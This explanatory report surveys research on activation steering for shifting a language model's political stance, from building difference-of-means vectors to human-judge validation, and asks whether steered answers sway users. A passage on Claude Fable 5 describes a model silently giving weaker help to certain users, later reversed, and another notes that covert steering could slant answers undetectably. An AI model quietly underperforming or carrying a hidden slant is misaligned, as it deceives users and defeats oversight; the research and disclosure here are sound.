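# Measuring whether steering a language model's stance from inside persuades its users

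## What it means to steer a model's stance from inside

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers inside it as it writes. Researchers developed it to study how models work and to make them safer, and they have used it to shift the topic, mood and toxicity of a text. It can also shift a text's stance, meaning the side it takes on a stated proposition and how strongly. Steering could therefore affect public opinion, because people ask chatbots political questions. An operator who steers a model also leaves no instruction in the conversation for anyone to find.

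Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour. A steered chatbot could answer as fluently as an unsteered one but favor one side more. Researchers know much less about whether that answer would change the user's opinion than about how steering changes the answer.

### From text to activations to the next word

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Software splits the user's question into tokens, and the model converts each token into a long list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released for anyone to download, the list has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers of computation. Each layer updates the list, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens, so by the middle of the network the numbers for "wage" also carry information about the words before it. These intermediate lists are called activations.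 After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

A model's weights are numbers fixed during training, and they stay the same for every user, whereas the model computes new activations for each text.

In an invented example, the model is given the words "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would" and assigns a 30% probability to "help" as the next word and 20% to "cost". To steer it, an operator adds another list of 4,096 numbers, the steering vector, to the activations at one of the middle layers. The remaining layers work from the altered numbers, and the probabilities might change to 15% and 40%. Each word the software picks becomes part of the text that the model continues, so steering the first few words can change the stance of a whole paragraph. Multiplying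 the vector by a larger number strengthens the effect, and multiplying it by a negative number reverses it.

One simple way to find such a vector, described in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, is to run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one set of activations from the other. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer made the older model GPT-2-XL write about weddings in more than 90% of its completions, up from about 2%.

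The political scientist Wendy Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, steered something much closer to a stance. Tam found a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats, then pushed the activations along it at layer 18 while the model completed the minimum-wage sentence above. With the same prompt and weights, the model cited an Economic Policy Institute study on higher earnings for about 41 million workers when steered left, and a Cato Institute study that put the cost at about $1,200 a year for the average family when steered right. Neither figure is reliable, because Tam also found that steering led the model to attribute invented statements to real people. The experiment covered 150 prompts and examined only the text, not what readers thought after reading it.

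Changing the strength of a steering vector can have less predictable effects than this example suggests. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on its strength. An operator who doubles the strength of a "minimum-wage vector" therefore cannot assume that the model will express the same opinion twice as strongly.

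### Four ways to give a model a lean

Activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations, is one of several ways a company could make its chatbot argue against a higher minimum wage. The company could also tell the model to stress job losses in a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's question. It could train the model further on essays that oppose the increase. If the chatbot looks things up before answering, the company could choose which sources it finds. These methods differ in who can use them and what traces they leave.

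| Method | Who can do it | What record it leaves | What a user could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The provider, a business building on the provider's model, or anyone running an open-weight model | Readable text in the configuration | Usually nothing, unless the provider publishes the prompt or the model repeats it |
| Further training | The provider, customers to whom it offers training, or anyone with the weights and the hardware | Training data and a new set of weights | Only the answers |
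| Chosen sources | Whoever runs the search tool or the document store | Source lists, ranking rules and search logs | The links in the answer, but not the pages left out |
| Activation steering | The provider, or the host of an open-weight model | A file of numbers and the code that adds them | Only the answers |

A system prompt is written in ordinary language, so it is the easiest of these to write and to check. xAI acknowledged that prompts can be checked this way when it published those for its chatbot Grok after an episode in May 2025. A steering vector is a list of several thousand numbers, and an auditor who obtained it would have to run the model with and without it to learn what it does.

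Ordinary users of a hosted chatbot can't add or inspect a steering vector, because steering requires access to the model's activations and providers do not normally expose them. People who run open-weight models themselves do have that access. A developer who posts as dlouapre searched a public catalogue of Llama 3.1 8B's internal features for one that would make the model fixate on the Eiffel Tower, and Tam ran every experiment on a single graphics processor. A company that hosts an open-weight model for the public can steer it just as a large provider can steer its own model, and its customers see no more of the model's internals than the large provider's customers do.

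Steering is not clearly stronger than the alternatives. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, steering made a model continue positive film reviews in a negative tone 39.5% of the time, compared with 26.5% for prompting, but the steered text was much less fluent. Steering and editing the weights are also less distinct than the table implies. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a widely discussed edit to a small model's weights works as a form of activation steering, with a push whose strength depends on the current activations. Someone could therefore build a steered stance into a model's weights before publishing them, and anyone who downloaded the model would run the steered version without adding anything.

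### Steering in public products

In the best-known public demonstration, from May 2024, researchers at Anthropic strengthened a feature they had found inside their model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature is a pattern of activations that appears when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, when a user asked how to spend $10, the altered model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic labelled this version a research demonstration and made it available for 24 hours to users who clicked a bridge logo.

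Anthropic's researchers tested political features on the same model later that year, with no public users. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports that turning up a feature linked to anti-abortion views increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. It also increased anti-immigration answers by about 22%, which the researchers had not expected.

The most important case for hidden steering came in June 2026 and did not involve politics. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard against people using it to develop competing frontier models. The model would still answer such requests, but less effectively, and the user would not be told. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduced the passage from the system card, the long safety document that accompanies a release. In it, Anthropic listed steering vectors among the possible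 methods, along with prompt changes and a light form of further training, and estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic accused of 'secret sabotage' as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities*, reported that researchers and developers objected within hours. Two days after the release, Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* that Anthropic had reversed the policy.

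Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) describes a visible replacement. In the company's apps, such a request now goes to an older model, and the user gets a notice. The card also confirms that the original intervention modified the model's capabilities at runtime, but it doesn't specify which of the listed methods Anthropic used. A major provider therefore ran a hidden intervention on a live product, possibly using steering vectors. The intervention targeted the quality of technical help, not anyone's opinions.

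No one has publicly documented a covert political use of activation steering, but one could have gone undetected. The research group Forethought points out in *Notes on Inference Integrity* that a provider could use the same kind of hidden, conditional change to make an impartial model favour a government, or could apply it only to supporters of one party. The provider could switch such a change on and off quickly, and outsiders would find it very hard to notice. The public learned of the Fable safeguard because Anthropic disclosed it, but a company tilting answers about the minimum wage would have strong reasons to keep that secret.

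### From a steered model to a changed opinion

For stance steering to influence the public, four things have to hold in sequence:

1. The vector changes the model's stance on the minimum wage, and does not merely make its text odd or vague.
2. The answer carries that stance in a form that a reader would take in.
3. The reader's attitude moves towards the side the answer favours.
4. Enough people receive such answers for the movement to matter.

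If any link fails, steering the model won't change the public's attitudes. Tam's completions are direct evidence for the first link and, at least for a single sentence, for the second. Evidence for the third comes from experiments that did not steer models through their activations. No known published study has both steered a model's debate stance from inside and then measured readers' attitudes, so any claim about the whole chain is an inference for now.

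The fourth link is easy to forget. A chatbot might have a million users, of whom 10,000 ask about the minimum wage in a given month. If the steered answer moves each of those 10,000 people by two points on a 100-point scale of support, average opinion among all the users shifts by 0.02 points. Steering across many topics for years would add up to more, if the effects last. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. This is less of an obstacle for a steered assistant than for a campaign's chatbot, because the assistant's user already has the question in mind.

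The third link can take several forms. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deceiving them. Under this distinction, a chatbot that openly argues against the rise is persuading if it cites real employment studies and manipulating if it makes them up. Framing works through selection and emphasis. One answer may begin with what low-paid workers would gain, and another with what small employers would pay. Even if every sentence in both is true, they may lead readers to weigh different things.

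Stance steering does not fit neatly under any one of these. The user can check each reason in the steered answer, but not the operator's decision to favor reasons for one side. If the chatbot also appears impartial, the user is deceived about its impartiality even when every fact is correct. A hidden slant is a lean of this kind in text that the reader has no reason to think is slanted.

Researchers need a randomised experiment to find out whether a hidden slant persuades anyone, because people who happened to read slanted answers may have differed from the start from people who did not. Suppose they recruit 2,000 adults and randomly assign half to read the chatbot's steered answer in favour of raising the minimum wage to $15, while the rest read the same chatbot's unsteered answer. Everyone then rates their support for a $15 minimum wage from 0 to 100. With groups this large, random assignment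 spreads prior opinions, incomes and party loyalties almost evenly between them, so any clear difference in the ratings is due to the steering.

Suppose the average is 58 among those who read the steered answer and 55 among the others, a difference of three points. To compare this difference with results from studies that used other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. If the SD is 25 points, the effect is 3 ÷ 25, or 0.12 SD. On a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5, an effect of 0.12 SD would be 0.18 points.

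How much to trust such a figure depends on the number of participants. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the three-point difference is about 2.2 points either way, so the true effect is probably above zero. With 100 in each group, the margin is about 7 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

Simon describes an experiment by Britain's AI Security Institute and others in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models. The participants' attitudes ended up differing from the control group's by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers had made those models persuasive through prompts and further training, and they paid people to take part in the conversations. A subtly slanted answer about the minimum wage, read once by someone who wanted information, might shift attitudes much less.

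## How a stance is found and moved in a model's activations

To slant a chatbot's answers about the minimum wage from inside, an operator first needs a steering vector for the desired stance. The usual way to get one is to do the same subtraction as in the "Love" and "Hate" example, but with many texts on each side. The arithmetic can be done by hand on a small example, but it is much harder to know what the resulting vector represents. A vector built from arguments about the minimum wage may also represent party loyalty, a writing style or a general readiness to agree.

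### Building a steering vector

The operator starts by collecting, say, 200 short passages in favour of a $15 minimum wage and 200 against it. The two sets should differ as little as possible except in stance, because any other consistent difference also ends up in the vector. If activists wrote the favourable passages and economists wrote the opposing ones, steering would change the tone along with the stance.

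In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) wanted to make a chatbot character more guarded. By "stance" they mean warmth or distance towards another person, not a side in a debate. When they contrasted guarded replies with ordinary assistant replies, steering either had little effect or produced answers that sounded like a help desk. They got the effect they wanted only after writing both sets of replies in the character's own voice.

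Next, the operator runs every passage through the model and records the activations at one layer, often only those for the last token, which draw on all the words before it. Each passage gives one list of numbers. The operator averages the lists for each side and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(pro) − mean(con)

Researchers call this the difference-of-means method. During generation, the activations h at the chosen layer then become:

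h′ = h + αv

The multiplier α is the steering strength. Suppose a model has three numbers in each list. The favourable passages average (2, 1, 0) and the opposing ones (0, 1, 2), so their difference, v, is (2, 0, −2). The middle number is the same in both averages, so steering doesn't change it. If the model's activations at some point in its answer are (1, 1, 1) and α is 0.5, the software adds (1, 0, −1) and gets (2, 1, 0), the average of the favourable passages. With α at −0.5, it gets (0, 1, 2), the average of the opposing ones. In a real model, later layers process the altered numbers, so reaching the favourable average does not guarantee a favourable answer.

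The operator also has to choose which layer to change. A very early layer holds little beyond the individual words, and a change at the last layer comes too late for further computation to work it into the wording. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) added its vector at layer 40, which left half the network to process the change. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared layers in Llama 3 8B. Changes at intermediate layers worked best, while changes at very early or very late layers either pushed the activations far outside their normal range or barely moved them.

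Operators mostly find the right steering strength, α, by trial and error. *From Behavior to Mechanism* describes a check in which the same prompts are also run with α at zero, and the software always picks the most probable next token. Any difference between the outputs must then come from the vector rather than chance.

### Other ways to find and apply a direction

A linear probe is a small classifier that learns one weight for each number in the activations and uses the weighted sum to predict a label, such as "for" or "against". The list of weights is as long as the list of activations, so an operator can use it as a steering vector. Unlike a difference of means, a probe accounts for how much each number varies within a group. In Llama 3 8B, Hu and colleagues found that probes distinguished left-leaning from right-leaning statements with 96% accuracy, compared with 92% for the difference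 of means. In a smaller Llama model, the figures were 95% and 74%.

The direction that best detects a stance isn't always the best one for changing it. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) used probes only to decide where to intervene. They steered with differences of means, which earlier research had found more effective. They intervened on attention heads, the components in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They trained a probe on every head in Llama 3.1 8B, selected the heads whose probes best separated liberal from conservative text, and added a separate vector to each, scaled to that head's normal variation.

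An operator can also start from features that the model already has. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most, and they steer by adding its direction to the model's activations. Anthropic found its Golden Gate Bridge feature this way.

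Chawla and Dhiman made an even narrower change, to a single neuron. They first tried four published single-neuron recipes, but none produced the guarded style they wanted. One, labelled "Partner", mostly inserted words such as "partner". A minimum-wage vector could fail similarly by making a model mention wages more often without changing its position.

All of these methods add a fixed direction. K-Steering, which Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, introduced, works out a new direction for each activation. It relies on a classifier with hidden layers of its own, which can learn curved boundaries between categories. While the model writes, the software calculates which small change to the current activations would most increase the classifier's score for the target category, and takes a step that way:

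h′ = h − α∇L(h)

Here L is a loss that falls as the classifier's score for the target rises, and ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest. Steering with a classifier is older than steering vectors. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) traces it to Plug and Play Language Models, a method from 2020.

Oozeer and colleagues tested K-Steering on DebateMix, a set of 978 debate questions that a model can answer in ten rhetorical styles, including moral framing, appeal to precedent and straw man. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, K-Steering raised a classifier's probability for the target style by 0.56, while a difference-of-means vector raised it by 0.02. But the classifier scored the model's final-layer activations, not its text. When a language model graded the text for the style with the largest gap in classifier scores, the two methods scored almost the same, 0.37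 and 0.38. DebateMix also measures how a model argues, not which side it takes, so a model could switch from precedent to moral framing and oppose the minimum wage in both answers.

### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B

Tam came closer to steering a stance, although the direction represents a party rather than a position on one issue. Tam used 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023, each labeled with its author's party. When asked to name the author's party, Llama 3.1 8B was right 64.4% of the time. Tam then trained a linear probe at every layer.

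Tam scored the probes by AUC, which here is the chance that a random Republican tweet gets a higher score than a random Democratic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Probes on the earliest layers scored between 0.53 and 0.70. AUC passed 0.92 by layer 14 and rose only slightly after that. The probe at layer 18, where Tam chose to intervene, scored 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets left out of its training.

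The difference of means at the same layer reached only 0.715, so it identified party in these tweets much less well than the probe did. Tam takes this gap as a sign that partisanship occupies more than one dimension. That may be true, but the probe is also a single direction, and a difference of means can do badly just because it ignores variation within each party.

Tam steered the model along the probe's direction on prompts about contested issues, with pushes of 15% to 30% of the activations' size. This reversed the stance of some completions. Given "Medicare for All would", the model described coverage for everyone in a fairer and more effective system after a leftward push, and "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a rightward one. The tone and the type of source also changed.

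The model produced invented quotations even at the weakest steering strength, where steering it to the right yielded a statement about a tax increase of 20–30%, falsely attributed to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks. Other completions included made-up quotations from Barack Obama and Anthony Fauci. The speakers' politics usually matched the direction of steering.

Pushing along the direction did not always produce the expected position. On repealing Obamacare, the model opposed repeal after both pushes. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, the leftward push produced the invented Obama quotation, which called the idea a "grave threat", while the rightward push produced an argument that a court of 13 would be constitutional. The rightward push therefore did not yield a conservative position in two of the five political examples that Tam printed. These examples are illustrations, and Tam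 does not report how many of the 150 prompts reversed or what a random push of the same size would have done.

Steering also changed the model's answers to some questions that are not openly political. Asked for the best places to move to, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Tam judged that steering did not change answers about cars and home energy.

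Tam also tried removing the partisan part of the activations, a procedure called ablation. In the three-number model, ablation changes activations of (2, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1), halfway between the two sides. In Llama, it turned the sentence about Bernie Sanders into a plain biographical note and made the one about the minimum wage balanced. But another completion still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", a conservative framing, and Tam found that others still leaned left.

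Tam offers three explanations, and more than one may be right. The model's lean may be spread through its weights, partisanship may have dimensions that the probe missed, or later layers may rebuild what the ablation removed at layer 18. Whatever the cause, deleting a "partisan direction" would not be enough for a company to promise neutral answers.

### What chatbot training does to the direction

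Meta trained the base model of Llama 3.1 8B to continue text, then trained it further into the Instruct model, which answers users. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the two on 84 prompts. The base model often took a side, while the Instruct model gave balanced text on every political prompt. The Instruct model's scores along the partisan direction covered less than a quarter of the base model's range.

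Tam had also identified five autoencoder features that matched recognisable party talking points and were sometimes active in the base model, but never in the Instruct model, on these prompts. Tam then steered both models with two of these features and asked them to complete a sentence about federal diversity programmes. The base model called the programmes "a joke" when Tam strengthened a feature for attacks on the Biden administration, and a moral imperative when the feature was for progressive advocacy. The Instruct model gave a balanced description both times. Tam concludes that the extra training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the text the model writes.

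This is hard to reconcile with the first study, in which the same Instruct model reversed its stance. One possible reason is that the steering effects differed in size. At the highest strength, the feature for attacks on Biden moved the partisan score by 1.46, while the full probe direction moved it by 12. The prompts may also have been formatted differently. In the first study's examples, the Instruct model continues the unfinished sentence as if completing a document, whereas in the second study's it opens like a chatbot, with phrases such as "a complex and sensitive topic". If the chat format protects against steering, a deployed assistant would be harder to slant than the first study's completions suggest.

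### Political steering beyond one party axis

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, steered political views before Tam did. According to Gurgurov and colleagues, the researchers used probes on attention heads to find a liberal–conservative direction and shifted the model's output along it. They measured ideology with DW-NOMINATE, a scale that places American lawmakers according to their votes. Tam used tweets instead because a voting score doesn't measure how partisans talk.

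Gurgurov and colleagues extended this approach to other languages. They built their vectors from 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts and applied them to 256 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, a quarter of the total. They then had the model agree or disagree with the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, using 11 wordings of the prompt. In English, the answers moved towards the chosen side with every wording. The English vectors also moved answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

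Steering damaged the answers in some languages much more than in others. At the main strength, steering toward liberal answers in Turkish raised the average number of useless answers from 0.6 to 32.8, more than half the test. In English and Slovenian, the same steering produced fewer than two. An operator who tuned a vector in English could easily miss the damage in other languages.

Tests of this kind also force the model to pick a side. Tam argues that this format may create some of the lean that researchers report, because it rules out a balanced answer. A person who asks a chatbot about the minimum wage usually gets several paragraphs, in which the model can hedge.

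Hu and colleagues questioned the single left–right axis and built separate vectors for economic, diplomatic, civil and social issues, using about 10,000 statements that GPT-4o wrote from 970 news headlines. The economic vector contrasts equality with markets. Steering Mistral 7B on a question about inherited wealth moved its answer towards redistribution or towards defending inheritance, depending on the direction. At a rightward strength of 1.5, the answer supported inheritance but still included some concerns about it.

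They also saw steering fail in the final layers. When they steered Mistral to the right on a statement about taxing the rich, "negative" became a likely next word in the later layers, but "subject" replaced it in the last two. "Subject" can begin an evasive answer such as "This is a subjective question". Llama 3 8B behaved similarly, with "neutral" becoming more likely when the steering contradicted the statement in the prompt.

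*Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) describes a method that aligns political directions across languages and uses them to push a model towards neutral answers. Political vectors can therefore be used to reduce a model's slant as well as to create one, and no one can tell from the vector file alone which its owner intends.

### Why steering fails on some inputs

A steering vector that works on average can have no effect on a particular question, or push the answer the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) traced part of this unreliability to the contrasting texts used to build the vector. Across 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, steering was more reliable when the difference in activations between the two texts in each pair pointed in roughly the same direction from pair to pair.

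Suppose the operator of the three-number model has only two pairs of texts. In the pair about wages in cities, the favourable text's activations differ from the opposing text's by (6, 0, −4). In the pair about small towns, they differ by (−2, 0, 0). The average is still (2, 0, −2), but in the small-town pair the first number is lower for the favourable text. Adding the vector raises that number, so it could make an answer about small towns less favourable. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when one straight line poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour.

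An operator may be able to predict from a model's activations whether steering will work before trying it. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested this on six models and 38 datasets in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They divided the squared distance between the two group averages by the spread within the groups, and this ratio correlated strongly with how well steering worked (r = 0.76).

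Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no such relationship across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, where the correlation between separation and success was −0.045. But the two studies measured different things. Bas and Novak used the distance between the averages without dividing by the spread, and a large distance means little if the texts on each side are widely scattered. They also graded free-form answers, while Bhattarai and Alhanai looked at shifts in the model's preference between two set options. The free-form result is more worrying for stance steering because users read the model's written answers.

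Bas and Novak also found that the target trait became more visible as steering strength rose from low to moderate, then faded at higher strengths, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Averaged over all their trials, steered answers scored 44 out of 100 for relevance, against about 80 for prompted ones. Steering did slightly better than prompting on personality traits but much worse on imitating public figures, which takes specific knowledge. It is unclear which of these a stance on the minimum wage resembles, because holding the stance takes only a tendency to favour one side, but arguing for it well takes facts.

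### Party, agreement and stance

A vector that reliably changes a model's answers may be changing something other than its stance. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows that a normal test can easily miss this. Sycophancy is a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Buchan built a vector against it for Llama 3 8B by subtracting the average activations before answers that agreed with the user from those before answers that disagreed. The steered model agreed less with users' opinions, which is what the usual test checks.

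Buchan's test put both sides of each topic to the model in separate conversations. For example, one user said cats are better than dogs, and another said the reverse. Before steering, the model agreed with both sides on seven of the 25 topics, and the vector cut agreement on those topics by 89%. But it also cut agreement with correct factual statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. With a more neutral prompt and weaker steering, agreement with correct statements fell from 100% to 70%. The vector reduced agreement in general, though not equally on every topic.

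A random direction produced almost none of the gap between opinions and facts, so the effect was not simply a result of disturbing the model. It also wasn't caused by the model representing the two kinds of agreement identically, because Buchan could tell them apart in its activations. The vector overlapped with both about equally. The same method hardly worked in Mistral 7B, where agreement on the sycophantic topics fell only from 96% to 85%.

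Very different vectors can also change how readily a model agrees. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that ready-made vectors for critical roles reduced sycophancy about as well as one designed to do so. So if a steered model stops endorsing a higher minimum wage, an operator can't tell from that answer alone whether the vector contains a view on wages, a party allegiance or a contrarian character.

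More questions would help to separate these. The table sets out what an operator should expect from three vectors, each with a positive strength.

| Vector | Contrasting texts | "A $15 minimum wage would help workers. Do you agree?" | "A $15 minimum wage would hurt workers. Do you agree?" | Questions about gun control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Party | Tweets by Democrats and by Republicans | More agreement | Less agreement | Answers move left |
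| Agreement | Replies that agree and replies that disagree | More agreement | More agreement | More agreement with whatever the user proposes |
| Support for a $15 minimum wage | Passages for and against it | More agreement | Less agreement | No change |

Real vectors will rarely represent only a stance. Tam's party direction also contains style. On 83 of the 84 prompts in *The Neutral Mask*, the feature that added most to the Instruct model's partisan score represented formal text with numbered points and cited sources. Of the 20 tweets Tam used to interpret that feature, 18 came from Republicans. Steering with Anthropic's abortion feature also changed answers about immigration.

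Hu and colleagues found that the overlap between stance vectors changes with depth. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, their vector for economic equality, a left-wing position, had a correlation of 0.85 with their vector for civil authority, a right-wing one. By layer 28 the correlation was −0.17. An operator who steered at layer 8 to make the model favour higher wages could also make it more sympathetic to strict policing. Steering at layer 28 would avoid most of the overlap, but would leave only a few layers in which to change the text.

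## What changes in the text when the stance is steered

Once an operator has a vector for supporting a $15 minimum wage, the next step is to read the steered answers. Some will take the intended side clearly. Others may take it vaguely, contradict themselves or leave out evidence that an unsteered answer would cite. Any of these problems could change how persuasive the answer is.

### Checking which side a text takes

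The most direct check is to ask people who don't know which answers are steered. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) did this with three reviewers, who saw each steered output beside its unsteered version, in random order, and chose the one that better fitted a named concept. Over 320 pairs, their majority choice agreed with a model judge's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

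People often disagree about stance, though. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people rated 200 free-form answers and differed from one another about as much as three model judges did. More raters would reduce this noise, but not if they see a machine's assessment first. The annotators in *Poli-Bias* (2026) saw an earlier judge's assessments and agreed with 80.6% of 1,000 labels. Labels made this way favour any new judge that resembles the earlier one.

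A classifier is practical to run on every answer, but it can pick up style along with position, as Tam's party direction did. Some classifiers are also not very accurate. The one Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) used to measure steered emotions in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* was right 66% of the time on a test set of six emotions.

Many steering studies now use a model judge, a language model that grades texts by written instructions. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three small models on 280 tweets about abortion. Human labellers marked 67.5% of the tweets as opposing abortion. One model marked 27.9% as opposing and the other two marked 43.9% each, mostly because they labelled opposing tweets as neutral. A judge that made this error would make a steering vector look weaker than it is.

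Totals can also be right by accident. One of Kotte's models estimated that 43.0% of another set of tweets were hateful, which matched the human figure exactly. It had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, and the two kinds of error cancelled out. An operator therefore has to compare a judge's labels with people's labels for each answer.

A second model judge is a poor substitute for human raters. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues had two judges from different model families grade the same texts. The judges' scores correlated at 0.93, but blind human ratings reproduced the main judge's ordering on only four of 15 behaviours. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out that close agreement between model judges on a contested question can hide disagreement between people.

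### Losing the stance in writing or in reading

A model can also fail to write the stance it was given, and a judge can misread what it wrote. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) measured the two errors together in *Stance Drift*. They gave a model a proposition and one of five stances, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", and asked for an argument of up to 100 words. Another copy of the model, which had not seen the instruction, then read the argument and picked the stance it expressed. They ran 100 trials on each of 112 debate propositions and calculated how often the picked stance matched the assigned one.

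None of the nine models preserved the stance more than 70% of the time under the standard prompts. GPT-4.1 did best at 68.6%, and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 59.3%. Moderate stances were preserved least often. GPT-5.4 recovered "Agree strongly" in 99.6% of cases but plain "Agree" in only 14.7%, usually because it turned a moderate stance into a strong one. Asking it to review its work and giving it more time to reason raised its overall score to 77.5%.

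To see where the stance was lost, Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on whether "the use of AI should be abandoned". When the instruction was to agree, most readers judged that all 20 arguments disagreed, so the error was in the model's writing. When the instruction was to disagree, people saw ordinary disagreement, and only the model reader rated it as strong. Individual people matched the majority reading 74.3% of the time, compared with 47.2% for GPT-5.4.

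This part of the study covered only one proposition. The models also received each stance as a letter standing for an option, which may have caused some of the reversals.

Liu and colleagues prompted their models, but an operator who steers a model faces the same problem. Suppose the operator wants the model to express mild support for a higher minimum wage and uses GPT-5.4 as the judge. GPT-5.4 might rate an answer as strong support when people would see mild support, and the operator would then turn the steering down too far. One of Kotte's models might rate the same answer as neutral, and the operator would turn the steering up.

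### What else changes with the stance

In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for unintended changes in the text. They steered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with difference-of-means vectors on 11 datasets containing 8,284 questions. Most of the questions concern the model's character or conduct, such as whether it would take a small reward now over a larger one later. A few are closer to public debate, including a set on LGBTQ rights and another on whether AI threatens humanity's existence.

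To build a list of features, the researchers had a model judge compare 288 pairs of steered and unsteered answers. The judge named 1,028 differences, which one person merged and trimmed to 26 features. The judge then scored answers on each feature from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). A person scored 120 pairs as a check, and the researchers kept the 15 features on which the person and the judge agreed well enough about the direction of change.

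There were 495 tests, one for each combination of three models, 11 datasets and 15 features. Steering produced a statistically significant change in 424 of them, or 86%. The table shows seven of the features.

| Feature | Significant changes under steering | Cases that a second vector restored |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Up in 94% of tests | Not tried |
| Contradiction | Up in 91% | Not tried |
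| Metaphor | Up in 76% | Not tried |
| Repetition | Up in 61% | 48% |
| Claims supported by evidence | Down in 49%, up in 33% | Not tried |
| Formality | Down in 46%, up in 30% | 83% |
| Depth of reasoning | Mostly up in Qwen, down in Llama and Gemma | 80% |

Ambiguity and contradiction rose consistently but remained uncommon, each appearing in fewer than 15% of the 120 pairs that a person checked. One steered Llama answer read "I must choose option (B) Yes is not correct in this case", which leaves the choice unclear. The loss of evidence can be harder to notice. When asked whether only the total amount of happiness matters morally, Qwen said no both with and without steering, but only the unsteered answer named philosophers who had held that view.

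Some of these changes may come from switching sides rather than from steering. A chatbot trained to be cautious tends to explain why it rejects a statement, and it may need fewer words to accept one. Adarsh and colleagues compared steered answers with unsteered ones, not with answers prompted to take the same side, so they cannot separate the two causes.

They also tried to undo the changes with a second vector. To restore formality, for example, they added d, the difference of means between formal and informal answers, alongside the original steering vector:

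h′ = h + αv + βd

Here β sets the strength of the correction, and its sign determines whether the feature is added or removed. The correction returned the feature to its original score in 78% of cases, and about 93% of those answers kept the behaviour that the first vector was meant to produce. Removing a feature that steering had introduced worked more often (83%) than restoring one it had removed (74%).

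The 78% is close to a best case because the researchers corrected only answers in which a feature had gone from one extreme to the other, and they raised β step by step until the judge's score returned to its starting point. They read 484 of the successful corrections and found that 74% had no obvious defect and 16% were repetitive. They tried only six features, which did not include evidence or ambiguity.

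Ong and colleagues found similar side effects in a larger study. They steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and graded the answers on 67 behaviours. Between a third and a half of the pairs of steered and graded behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, so simply disturbing the model does not explain the effects.

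Most of the variation was in how elaborate or terse the answers were. A minimum-wage vector that behaved this way might produce a detailed case for the increase at positive strength and a curt case against it at negative strength. If the detailed case persuaded more people, a researcher could wrongly conclude that readers are easier to persuade for the increase than against it.

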